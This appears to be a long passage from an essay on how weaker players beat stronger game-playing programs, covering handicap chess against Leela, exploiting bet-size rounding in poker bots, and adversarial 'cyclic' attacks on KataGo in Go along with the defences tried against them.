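Nakamura also drew a match at queen odds, played at the even faster bullet speed. He lost the rook-odds match even though he had White, and so the first move, in eight of the fourteen games. The missing rook helped him less than he had expected. The record against the top 50 begins in February 2025 and probably includes those games.

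The Jerusalem event is the best test at a slow time control. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes 31 rook-odds games played on 29 November 2025. The human players were rated from 1900 to 2463, with an average of 2166. Most used physical boards, and they competed for prize money. Leela replied at blitz speed and played up to twelve games at once on one home computer.

In the games Leela won, its opponents usually missed something in a deep complication that a master could have found with enough time. Obvious blunders were rare. Leela gradually reduced its disadvantage until one serious error by its opponent made the game close, and then won through the opponent's further small errors. The five people who beat it simplified into winning endgames.

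Lichess calculates an accuracy score by comparing a player's moves with Stockfish's choices. Nobody in Jerusalem won at rook odds with a score below 97%, and some players lost with 90% to 92%. This supports the view that a person needs to play very accurately to keep the extra rook. But the score also depends on the position, and the winners may have scored higher partly because they had made their games simpler.

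### More time for people to think

Leela also replied at blitz speed in Jerusalem, so the slower time limit gave extra time only to the people. The Leela Chess Zero project compared the two speeds using performance ratings, which combine a player's results with the strength of the opposition. The bot's rating was 2909 against the top grandmasters in blitz and 2321 in Jerusalem, a drop of almost 600 points. The usual estimate of how much people improve from blitz to classical chess is about 500 points, so the project inferred that extra time helps people more in odds games than in normal chess.

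Thinking time clearly matters a great deal, but the figures are only weak evidence that it matters more than usual in these games. Leela often allows a draw by repetition when it is still far behind, and weaker players are more likely to accept, which lowers its performance rating against them. In Jerusalem, its rating against titled players alone was 2417, about 490 points below its blitz figure, which is close to the normal difference.

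Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a public test with a smaller change in thinking time. Leela played without its queen and its opponents without a knight. The project offered $300 to the first player with a positive score over 30 consecutive games. With three minutes per player for the whole game, Leela scored over 86% in about 300 games against strong opponents. The organisers then allowed one extra second per move.

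Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so the extra second per move added over a minute to the original three minutes. The grandmaster Jeffery Xiong eventually won the prize with a total score of 20–14. The international master Felix Xie had the next best result, 25–32, and nobody else came close to an even score. Leela's performance rating was over 100 points higher at the faster speed, but people played most of the slower games after gaining experience at the faster one.

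Xiong had lost more games than he won on his first day. He said his earlier practice against the queen-odds bot had helped, so he may have improved his own model of the opponent. Leela often aimed for closed positions, where people with a large advantage but only seconds per move struggled to make progress without giving back material. In the 1990s, people had used closed positions against computers.

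The second challenge, at two-knight odds, began on 21 March 2026 with three minutes per player and no extra time per move. Kacper Drozdowski, an international master, had just beaten that bot convincingly in test games with an extra second per move, but not at queen-for-knight odds. Kaufman still expected that only one of the world's best blitz players would win the prize.

### Biases in the game records

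*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* sorts many of the million online games by handicap, rating and time control, and gives two reasons why the results probably understate what people can do against Leela. People who win consistently often stop or choose a harder handicap, while losing can keep people interested. People also tend to copy Leela's fast play, and so play worse than they would against another person.

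Players may also resign too early because the games are unrated and Leela always accepts a rematch. In the data, one user with more than a thousand games distorted the result for a whole rating group. A commenter rated about 2470 at blitz lost his first games at queen odds, gradually worked out how to play, and stopped after about 70 games, when he had scored over 50%. His record therefore includes his early losses but few games with his improved strategy.

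The Jerusalem event avoided some of these problems because people had plenty of time and a financial reason to keep playing. However, the organisers moved first-round winners to knight odds, so those players didn't get a second game at rook odds, which slightly favoured Leela's record. Twelve of the 17 rook-odds players were aged 12 to 23 and may have been stronger than their ratings. Leela's 71% score has a statistical margin of about 13 percentage points either way because it comes from only 31 games.

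The two searches in Joshi's comparison faced the same opponent, so differences between human opponents could not affect the result. The comparison is the best evidence that search-contempt itself improves play, while the matches are better evidence of how well the complete bots do against people.

### Simplification as the counter-strategy

An ordinary engine can be much easier to beat at queen odds. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess* (2023), the blogger titotal, whose estimated rating was only about 1100, reports playing Stockfish 14 at full strength. He won about 90% of games at queen odds and 50% when Stockfish had no bishops. At rook odds he won about 2%, and he lost around twenty games before his first draw.

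He avoided unnecessary tactics and exchanged pieces whenever he could. By the usual piece values, he began with 39 points against Stockfish's 30, an advantage of 30%. If both sides lose all their bishops and knights, the count becomes 27 against 18, an advantage of 50%, and the remaining game has fewer tactics. His extra rook helped less because it began in the corner and usually became useful only late in the game. Until then, he was effectively playing Stockfish on equal terms.

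Leela's queen-odds bot is far harder to beat. According to its developers, a person must be nearly as strong as an international master to break even against it in blitz. This is not a controlled comparison with titotal's games, since the people, engines and playing conditions all differed. But it fits Joshi's finding that deeper calculation is not enough in an odds game if the program assumes its opponent calculates equally well.

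Exchanging pieces can help even a beginner. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* who had played only about fifteen normal games played the bot with its bishops and knights removed. He won on about his tenth attempt, after giving up some material to force an exchange. With so few pieces left, Leela had few possible moves, and he could check that he was safe against each one without looking far ahead.

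Blocking the position is another way to simplify, but it can waste the extra material. In Kaufman's thread, Pablo Ignacio Restrepo reported fourteen blitz games against the rook-odds bot. In several of them he locked the pawns and moved his king back and forth while Leela searched for a way through. This saved some draws, but overall he drew five games and lost nine despite starting each one a rook ahead.

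A rough calculation shows why shorter and simpler games help the person. Suppose someone makes a decisive mistake on 1% of moves. The chance of getting through 70 moves without one is 0.99^70, or about 49%. If exchanges reduce the error rate to 0.5%, the chance rises to 70%. If they also shorten the game to 40 moves, it reaches 82%. A larger handicap helps too, because the person can survive more than one mistake.

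Complexity therefore helps a player who is behind in material but calculates better. Leela would lose against correct play, so it can win only if its opponent makes mistakes, and it can judge complicated positions better than the person can. The person already has enough material to win and gains from simplifying to positions that are easy to win.

In these matches, the stronger planner complicated the game, and the weaker one usually did best by making it easier to calculate, much as David Levy did with quiet positions against early programs. If a person without extra material copied Leela's style against a strong engine, the engine would be better equipped to handle the complications.

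## Match records: poker professionals against programs

The poker professionals who played programs in 2015 and 2017 faced opponents that calculated far more than they could. One way to complicate the game was to bet amounts that the program had not planned for. Such bets led the 2015 program into serious mistakes, but the 2017 program, from the same university, could calculate responses to many of them during play.

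The game was heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker for two players. Each player holds two private cards, and five public cards appear over four betting rounds. At each turn a player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the opponent's bet) or raise by any whole number of chips they have left. Both players begin every hand with 20,000 chips, and one must put in a "big blind" of 100 chips before the betting starts. Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb). Professionals consider 50 mbb a sizable margin, and a player who folded every hand would lose 750 mbb.

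### Why a position has no value of its own

In poker, unlike chess, the value of a position depends on what each player believes about the other's cards and on how each would have played other hands. If a player bets only with strong cards, the opponent can fold every time, and the bet gains nothing. The same bet earns more if the player sometimes makes it with weak cards.

*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* shows how limited lookahead can fail when a choice is hidden, using a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1 point, or 2 if either player chose scissors. Player 1 chooses first, in secret. In equilibrium, both players choose rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%, and every choice against this strategy is worth 0 on average. If Player 1 searches one move ahead using these correct values, all three choices score 0, so the search does not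 rule out playing rock every time. An opponent who noticed could always play paper and win a point per game.

A poker program has to track each player's range, which is the probability of each of the 1,326 possible private hands given the actions so far. Two positions with the same public cards and pot can have different values because the players reached them with different ranges.

### Planning for a few bet sizes

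No-limit hold'em has more than 10^160 decision points. For years, the strongest programs solved a much smaller game of around 10^14 situations in advance and used its solution in the real one. To shrink the game, they treated similar hands as identical (card abstraction) and included only a few bet sizes, such as half the pot or the whole pot (action abstraction). When the opponent bet some other amount, the program rounded it to one of those sizes.

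An invented example shows how an odd-sized bet can exploit the rounding. In the last betting round, the pot holds 100 chips and the program has a middling hand. The human has either a very strong hand, which wins if the program calls, or a worthless one, which loses. A bluff of b chips wins 100 if the program folds and loses b if it calls, so calling with probability 100 / (100 + b) makes bluffing unprofitable. The program has planned for bets of 100, which it calls half the time, and 300, which it calls a quarter of the time. It rounds any other bet to the nearer of the two.

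| Human player's hand | Bet | Program rounds it to | Program calls | Average gain from the bet | Gain if the program answered the actual bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 199 | 100 | 50% | 99.5 chips | 66.6 chips |
| Worthless | 201 | 300 | 25% | 24.75 chips | 0 |

With the strong hand, neither of the bet sizes the program has planned for would earn more than 75 chips. The player gains from both bets without searching ahead, but has to know what those sizes are and how the program rounds.

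Random rounding closes this particular gap. Ganzfried (2015), in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, gives a formula that rounds a bet x down to the next planned size A, instead of up to B, with probability

(B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x))

where all sizes are multiples of the pot. A bet of 200 chips in the example becomes 100 one time in three and 300 two times in three. The program then calls with probability 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/3, which is exactly right for a bet of twice the pot.

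But if the bet comes in an earlier round, the error persists. After a bet of 200 and a call, the pot holds 500 chips, while the program continues with a plan made for a pot of 300 or 700. Further odd bets can increase the error.

### Claudico in 2015

Sam Ganzfried, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built the poker program Claudico at Carnegie Mellon University. In April and May 2015 it played 80,000 hands in Pittsburgh against four leading professionals: Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les. To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers dealt each hand twice, with the two sides' cards swapped. The professionals won by 732,713 chips, or about 92 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

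Although that margin is large by professional standards, poker results vary so much that it was statistically significant at the 90% level but not at 95%. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes the result as on the very edge of the statistical test.

Ganzfried describes two hands that Claudico lost through rounding. In one, it had put in almost 10,000 chips when it had to decide whether to risk the rest of its stack. It needed to win only about 25% of the time for a call to be profitable, and its actual chance against the opponent's hand was about 33%. Claudico folded, using a plan for a player who had put in about 7,000, because it had rounded down a raise. Such a player would need to win about 32.5% of the time.

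In another hand, a professional raised by slightly less than the smallest raise in Claudico's plan. Claudico had about a 3% chance of treating this as a call, and it did. It later folded a good hand after putting in about three quarters of its chips.

Polk reviewed the logs with Ganzfried and agreed that both folds would have been reasonable if the pot had been the size Claudico's plan assumed. He considered this mismatch Claudico's biggest weakness. Two hands are too few to tell how much of the 92 mbb came from odd-sized bets, since the professionals were also experts at ordinary play. They do show that a small change in a bet could make Claudico misjudge a simple decision, despite the months of supercomputer time used to prepare it.

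Claudico also made unusual bets. Human players mostly bet between half the pot and the whole pot, while Claudico sometimes bet a tenth of the pot and at other times bet 20,000 chips into a pot of 500. Its developers removed the largest bets partway through the match because the program was bluffing with the wrong hands. Kim later told Ganzfried that, by the professionals' own analysis, these bets had been making money.

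### A simple exploiter that looks one action ahead

A program's exploitability is the amount its strategy loses to the opponent that best exploits its weaknesses, beyond what an equilibrium strategy would lose. Match results do not show this amount, and nobody can compute it exactly for a game as large as no-limit hold'em. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, found a lower bound on it with a very simple exploiting strategy they call local best response.

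The exploiter starts by treating all the program's possible hands as equally likely. After each of the program's actions, it multiplies the probability of every hand by the chance that the program would have acted this way with it. It then values each possible raise of a chips as

f · P + (1 − f) · [w · (P + a) − (1 − w) · (c + a)]

where P is the pot, c is the cost of calling, f is the chance that the program folds, and w is the exploiter's chance of winning if it does not. This assumes that nobody bets again after the raise. The exploiter picks the action with the highest value, or folds if none is above zero.

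Lisý and Bowling tested the exploiter on programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition and on "Full Cards", a program that distinguished every hand but planned only for pot-sized and all-in bets. Full Cards played with half the usual stack. The table gives the exploiter's winnings in milli-big-blinds (mbb). In the last two columns, the exploiter only checked or called until the third betting round.

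| Program | Exploiter may only fold or call | Pot-sized and all-in bets too | 56 bet sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (2014) | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot (2016) | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 (2016) | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Full Cards | −424 | −536 | 2,403 |

The three competition programs lost more than 3,000 mbb to the best version of the exploiter, over four times what they would have lost by folding every hand. In the 2016 competition, less than 24 mbb had separated the top three programs. Success against other programs was therefore a poor guide to how easily a program could be exploited.

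The programs lost mainly because they treated different hands as identical. The exploiter won nearly as much from Hyperborean with standard bet sizes as with odd ones, and it won more from Slumbot with standard sizes. Full Cards shows the effect of rounding alone. It beat the exploiter comfortably when it had planned for every bet but lost 2,403 mbb when it had to round bet sizes. Random rounding reduced this loss only to about 1,981 mbb.

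The exploiter also did better when it waited to use all 56 bet sizes. Against Hyperborean, it won only 574 mbb when it used them from the first round, because its large early bets either made the program fold while the pot was small or committed the exploiter's chips before it had enough information.

This is the clearest case so far of a planner with very short lookahead beating opponents that had used far more computation. Kroer and Sandholm's hardness results apply to finding the best exploitation, and here a crude method was enough to win. But the planner could look up the exact probability of every action its opponents might take with every hand, whereas a human professional has to infer these probabilities from play.

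### How Libratus answered odd bets

Brown and Sandholm's next major program, Libratus, played 120,000 hands over 20 days in January 2017 against Kim, Les, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, who shared a prize pool of $200,000. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* reports that Libratus won by 147 mbb and beat each of the four individually. The 95% margin of error was ±77 mbb, so luck is a very unlikely explanation.

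Like Claudico, Libratus computed a plan for the whole game in advance. From the third betting round on, or earlier if little of the game remained, it replaced this plan by re-solving, which produced a new and more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand. Each time a professional then made a bet that the current strategy did not include, Libratus re-solved with that exact bet added, so it did not carry a wrong pot size forward.

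Re-solving is difficult because of the problem in the rock-paper-scissors example. If a program assumes that the opponent has followed its own advance plan up to this point, the opponent can gain by playing differently. Claudico had used this unsafe form of re-solving in the last round. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, developed a safer version, which works as follows:

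1. For every hand the opponent might hold, the program estimates what that hand could have earned from the best bet size in the original plan.
2. It sets up a new game that begins after the actual bet. At the start, the imaginary opponent can take this estimated amount or play on.
3. It looks for a strategy that gives the opponent no reason to play on with any hand.

If re-solving succeeds, the opponent gains nothing by choosing an unusual bet size. In a small poker game where the program had left out one of three bet sizes, rounding made it exploitable for 1,465 mbb. Safe re-solving reduced this to 119 mbb. In another test, with no unusual bets, unsafe re-solving raised exploitability from 41 mbb to 397 mbb, while safe re-solving lowered it to 10 mbb.

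Libratus still rounded most odd bets in the first two rounds, where re-solving would have taken too long, but its plan covered many more sizes there, which kept the rounding errors small. Each day, as the professionals searched for weak spots, the program recorded which first-round sizes they used most and how far these were from the nearest planned size. It used these records to choose about three sizes, computed answers to them overnight, and added each answer to its plan if the calculation had made enough progress by morning.

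Libratus also made its own bets harder to prepare for. When it first re-solved a hand, it raised or lowered all its bet sizes by a random amount of up to 8%.

The match cannot show how much these methods contributed, because Libratus also had a better advance plan than Claudico, and two of its four opponents had not played Claudico. The small-game tests are better evidence that re-solving removes most of the gain from odd-sized bets.

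### DeepStack and Pluribus: better values at the depth limit

Libratus re-solved only when it could compute to the end of the hand. A program that re-solves earlier has to stop its search before the end and assign values to positions that have no fixed value.

DeepStack, developed mainly at the University of Alberta, uses neural networks trained on about 11 million random poker situations (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, *DeepStack*, 2017). The networks take the pot, the public cards and both players' ranges, and estimate what every possible hand is worth to each player. DeepStack re-solves before each of its actions. It usually looks ahead only to the end of the current betting round and uses the networks' estimates for later play. It considers few bet sizes for future actions, but always starts from the actual pot, so it doesn't need to round the opponent's last bet.

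In late 2016, DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won by 492 mbb, with a margin of error of 220. A method that removes much of the luck of the cards gave 486, with a margin of error of 40. Eleven players completed the full 3,000 hands, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. Most of the professionals were not specialists in the two-player game, so the result is not comparable with Libratus's 147 mbb.

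The local best response exploiter lost to DeepStack by more than 350 mbb in every setting, including one with 56 bet sizes in the second round, where DeepStack relies most on its networks. This rules out the easy exploits that worked on older programs, though a more capable exploiter might still find weaknesses.

*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* instead lets the opponent choose how to play after the depth limit. The program prepares several continuations, or strategies for the rest of the hand, and calculates a value for each. The imaginary opponent picks the most damaging one, but must make the same choice in positions it cannot tell apart. In the rock-paper-scissors game, always playing rock would lose to a continuation that always plays paper, so the search has to mix its choices.

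Brown, Sandholm and Amos tested this by betting three quarters of the pot against a program that had planned only for bets of half the pot and the full pot. With a single continuation, re-solving did worse than rounding. With 16, it did almost as well as planning for the bet from the start. Their program Modicum, which ran on an ordinary four-core processor, also beat two earlier champion programs by 6 and 11 mbb. With a single continuation, it lost to the first by 10 mbb and roughly tied the second.

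Pluribus extended the method to six players. At the depth limit of its search, every player can choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand (Brown and Sandholm, 2019). One is the strategy Pluribus computed before play, and the other three are versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. In the first betting round, if an opponent's bet differs slightly from the sizes in that precomputed strategy, Pluribus rounds it to a nearby size. If the difference is large, it searches for a new strategy. In later rounds it always searches.

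### What equilibrium play rules out

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average to any opponent, as long as the players alternate seats or neither seat has an advantage. It includes a response to every legal bet, including unusual ones. A player who complicates the game against it can make pots larger and results more variable, but cannot gain on average and may lose. Raising complexity can therefore be profitable on average only if it exploits differences between the program's strategy and an equilibrium.

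That gap can be very small. In limit hold'em, where bets have a fixed size, the program Cepheus essentially reached equilibrium in 2015, after more than 900 processor-years of computation. In the no-limit game, Moravčík and colleagues proved a bound on the gap for DeepStack's method. If the errors in the values at the depth limit are below ε and the solver runs for T rounds, the strategy's exploitability is less than

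k₁ε + k₂/√T

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. Better values and more computation therefore leave less for an opponent to exploit. The version that played the professionals does not have this guarantee, because it considered only a few bet sizes to save time.

An opponent may not benefit from a weakness in a program's planning unless it targets that weakness. Libratus beat Baby Tartanian8, a program that rounds odd bet sizes, by 59 mbb when it used only the sizes Baby Tartanian8 had planned for, and by 63 mbb when it could use its own. Each result had a margin of error of 28 mbb, so they do not show that odd sizes helped. Libratus did not choose its bets to exploit rounding, whereas the exploiter that beat Full Cards did.

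Another drawback of equilibrium play is that it doesn't deliberately exploit a weak opponent. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) notes that depth-limited programs usually assume both sides will play an equilibrium beyond the program's lookahead, and studies strategies that exploit opponents there. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trained a program to exploit flawed opponents while holding up against equilibrium ones, but only in Kuhn and Leduc poker.

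The guarantee fails with more than two players. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player secretly picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far from the others as possible. With three players, any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium. On a clock face, one player might pick 12 from the equilibrium 12, 4 and 8, another might pick 1 from 1, 5 and 9, and the third might pick 11 from 11, 3 and 7. Each has followed an equilibrium, but the player at 12 has an opponent close by on both sides. Because a player in such a game can do badly without making any identifiable mistake, opponents might profit from unexpected play even against a program without the kind of gap that matters in two-player games.

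Pluribus beat five professionals at a time over 10,000 hands, winning an average of 48 mbb (thousandths of a big blind) per hand, with a standard error of 25. Each player kept a fixed alias, so the professionals had some chance to learn their opponents' habits.

In a second test, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and lost by 40 and 25 mbb respectively. Brown and Sandholm suggest that Ferguson may have lost less partly because he tended to fold in difficult, unfamiliar situations. Folding this way would be similar to exchanging pieces against Leela, but the difference between the two players' results could easily be due to luck.

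### Language models at the poker table

Language models have no computed equilibrium strategy to follow. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested several against GTO Wizard, a program that plays close to equilibrium. With ordinary prompts, GPT-5.5 lost by 132 mbb, Claude Opus 4.7 by 170 and Claude Opus 4.6 by 204. In one hand, Claude Opus 4.6 held a four with two more on the table, but reasoned as though it held a king and a queen that matched nothing on the table.

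GTO Wizard was not targeting the models' particular mistakes, so a player who did could expect to win at least as much as it did. Misreading a simple hand suggests that unusual situations could cause more errors, but Li and colleagues did not test unusual bets separately.

They reduced the losses to between 57 and 87 mbb by giving the models rules written by experienced players. Before each decision, a fixed program classifies the situation by criteria that include about 60 betting patterns and 46 bet-size thresholds, then shows the model only the relevant advice. A player who knew the thresholds could try bets just above or below them, as in the rounding example. Whether this would work depends on how sharply the advice changes at each threshold and how closely the model follows it.

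Short matches reveal little about whether odd bets make a program play worse. *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026) reports 100 hands per model against Slumbot. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, finished 2,785 mbb ahead, while GPT-5 finished only 120 mbb ahead. The result of the Claudico match was still uncertain after 80,000 hands, so 100 hands are too few to show even which model plays better.

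## Trained adversaries in Go: weak players that beat superhuman programs

Lisý and Bowling wrote the formula that their poker exploiter followed. In Go, researchers have instead trained neural networks to find a program's weaknesses by playing against it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) describes a player that wins most of its games against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, but loses to a human novice.

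In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying all of its liberties, the empty points next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

### Training against a frozen opponent

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Like Leela Chess Zero, it uses a neural network to guide a Monte Carlo tree search. The search is limited to a set number of visits per move, roughly the number of positions examined. Wang and colleagues estimated that the 2022 version was stronger than any human player when it had more than about 128 visits.

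They trained the adversary as follows:

1. It plays against a fixed copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves.
2. When it searches, it uses its own network for its own moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies.
3. It starts against an early version of KataGo without search. Whenever it wins often enough, it faces a later version or one that searches more, up to 131,072 visits.

The adversary can run KataGo's network on any position but cannot see the values inside it. The second step gives it an opponent model, which is imperfect because it predicts the replies KataGo would make without searching. An early adversary won 15% of its games against KataGo playing with eight visits when it ignored KataGo's search, and 88% when it made its model more accurate by simulating that search in full. Full simulation is too slow to use against a victim with a large search budget.

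That early adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, when the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers then forbade KataGo to pass while the result was undecided, and trained a second adversary, which exploited a much more serious weakness. Its training took 2,223 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), about 14% of what KataGo's training had used.

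### How the cyclic attack works

The adversary places a small group of stones in one quarter of the board, where it looks certain to be captured. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join into a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside while KataGo plays elsewhere. Finally, the adversary fills the ring's last liberties and captures it. The ring is usually large enough for its capture to decide the game.

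In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, KataGo rated its chance of winning above 90% before the tenth move. The adversary began the small inner group on move 20 and started surrounding the ring on move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move as late as move 189, but it played elsewhere and lost the game.

A person can usually defend by capturing the stones inside the ring before the adversary captures the ring. The attack therefore meets the condition for a weaker side to gain from difficult positions, because it greatly raises the program's error rate in positions that people find easy. It is also risky, because the adversary gives up most of the board to set up the ring and loses heavily if the capture fails.

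The adversary used 600 visits per move in all the games below.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The adversary won without looking further ahead than KataGo, and giving it more than 600 visits did not improve its results.

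### The novice who beats the adversary

One of the researchers, a Go novice, played the adversary twice and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The adversary also played over 2,300 games against the public on the Go server KGS, where its rank settled at about 17 kyu, a novice's level. It predicted people's moves with KataGo's network, which may have weakened its play, though Wang and colleagues doubt a better model would have helped much.

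These games show that the adversary is not simply a better Go player than KataGo. The experiment is the clearest controlled evidence from any game that a generally weaker player can beat a much stronger planner.

KataGo's playing strength may even have made it more vulnerable. Partway through training, the adversary's win rate was rising against late versions of KataGo without search but falling against an early, weaker version. The team's Go expert noticed that the early version made more defensive moves when it was far ahead. Many were unnecessary, but some happened to save the threatened group. Human beginners often play this way too.

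The adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained against. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, although even the best human players almost never beat either program. It still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies, so its predictions were often wrong.

A person who understood the attack could transfer it far better. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then used the attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on KGS, and also won after giving it three, five and nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with nine extra stones would be virtually certain to beat anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero with 100,000 visits each. Other people have since used the attack against several more programs.

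### Short horizon or blind spot?

Against the cyclic attack, KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. This looks like a horizon effect, but a blind spot could produce the same pattern if the network wrongly rates the ring as safe even when the capture is within reach of the search.

More search can correct either kind of error, so the fact that it helps does not show which kind KataGo made. The relevant evidence is how much search KataGo needs when the capture is close. Wang and colleagues took games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move, found the last position in each where it could still have won, and let it search again with more visits. In six of these positions, the capture came only three moves after the decisive mistake. The table lists these six separately from a more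 general set of ten.

| Visits | Winning move found, general set | Winning move found, three moves from capture |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 6 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 6 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 | 2 of 6 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 | 2 of 6 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 | 4 of 6 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 | 5 of 6 |

Three moves is very shallow for such a search. If KataGo considered three options per turn, 1,600 visits would cover every line six moves deep. Yet it failed in all six positions even with 5,000 visits, and it still chose the wrong move in one of them with a million. Limited depth therefore cannot be the main fault. More likely, the network evaluates the ring as safe, so the search uses few of its visits on the moves that capture or save it.

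A second test keeps the depth constant and changes only the shape. Wang and colleagues took positions with a ring and broke the ring by changing one or two stones. This hardly affected the score and left the best moves and the fate of every group the same, but it drastically changed the network's evaluation.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) repeated this with a different program on a small board. Black was winning, but with 512 visits the program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, that estimate fell to 1.7%. The capture was no nearer than before, so the ring shape must have caused the error. With 2,048 visits, the program also judged the original position correctly.

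Go programs also have blind spots that don't involve rings. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, looked for positions where adding one or two meaningless stones makes a program blunder. They counted a stone as meaningless if, according to a stronger search, adding it changed the chance of winning no more than a pass would. They also required that the program play well without the extra stones, and that the same move be right with or without them.

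In 58% of the games they examined from AlphaGo Zero, an earlier Go program, they found at least one position where two such stones made KataGo, searching with 50 visits, play a losing move. When KataGo played without search, they succeeded in over 90% of games. Amateur players who checked the examples agreed in 90% of cases that KataGo's move was obviously inferior.

This is good evidence of faulty evaluation, since the extra stones don't change the important lines of play, but it does not show a practical way to win. Wang and colleagues point out that a real opponent can't place stones for both sides, and that anyone who could would have easier ways to win. KataGo's network also takes recent moves into account, so the changed position implies that KataGo has just made a pointless move.

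### Delay protects the blind spot from search

Evidence also suggests that KataGo's limited search horizon contributes to its losses. Wang and colleagues compared 25 of the adversary's wins against KataGo with a small search budget and 25 against KataGo with ten million visits. The capture came an average of 6.4 moves after the decisive mistake in the first group and 8.4 in the second. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. During training, too, the adversary began to beat searching opponents consistently only when its captures came later.

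KataGo misplayed some of these positions even with a very large search budget. The researchers took five positions from games it had lost with a million visits per move and let it search each one with a billion visits. It chose a losing move every time.

More search helps more against a second weakness, whose consequences come without much delay. Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary that gets KataGo to give away two stones. This would be harmless if KataGo could capture one stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids it, so an adversary group that seemed dead survives. This "gift attack" won 91% of games against a December 2023 version of KataGo with 512 visits, but its success fell sharply beyond about 1,000 visits. A later cyclic adversary still won 27% of its games against the same version with 65,536 visits.

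In the gift attack, the consequence comes a small, fixed number of moves after the victim's mistake, while in the cyclic attack the attacker can delay it by almost any number of moves to match how far ahead the victim searches.

Readers of *Beyond the Board*, an online post about these experiments, disagreed about the cause. One commenter, gwern, suspected that the attacks push the disaster too far ahead for the network to detect and that the search then neglects those lines. KataGo's developer, David Wu, replied that the gift attack involves no horizon effect and exploits a blind spot two or three moves deep. He had found that the network's predictions in these positions did not change with the repetition rule, although the rule decides the result. His evidence is convincing for the gift attack, but both views are partly right about the cyclic attack, because KataGo's mistake begins with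 a blind spot and delay makes the mistake harder for search to correct.

Wang and colleagues also built a position by hand that is closer to a pure horizon problem. Black wins by following a simple rule, reconnecting two groups whenever White plays between them, but must do this for many moves without a mistake. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the time. The researchers suspect that the length of the task caused the losses, though they did not test this separately.

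### Three attempts at a defence

Wu attributes the cyclic weakness to the network passing information from stone to stone without being able to detect when that information has gone all the way round a ring. The network may then count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe. Rings are also rare when KataGo plays itself, so training gave it little chance to correct the error.

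From December 2022, Wu tried to fix this weakness by having KataGo start about 0.08% of its training games from hand-picked positions with rings. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 400 games against a new version with 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of games against the same version with 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

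Tseng and colleagues tested this defence on later versions and tried two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo against it. In the other, they trained a new program from scratch, using a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network processes the board in small neighbourhoods, which might explain why KataGo loses track of a ring, whereas a vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly.

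| Defence | An earlier adversary wins | A newly trained adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| More positions added, May 2024 | 3% at 4,096 visits | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | About 3% at 300 visits | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

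The first three defences worked well against adversaries the program had already faced, but none stopped a new one. A human player would see little difference between the attacks and could defend against all of them in the same way. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu points out that rings can differ in size, liberties, the state of the stones inside and many other respects. An adversary finds one or two combinations that work, so training against it leaves the program vulnerable to the others.

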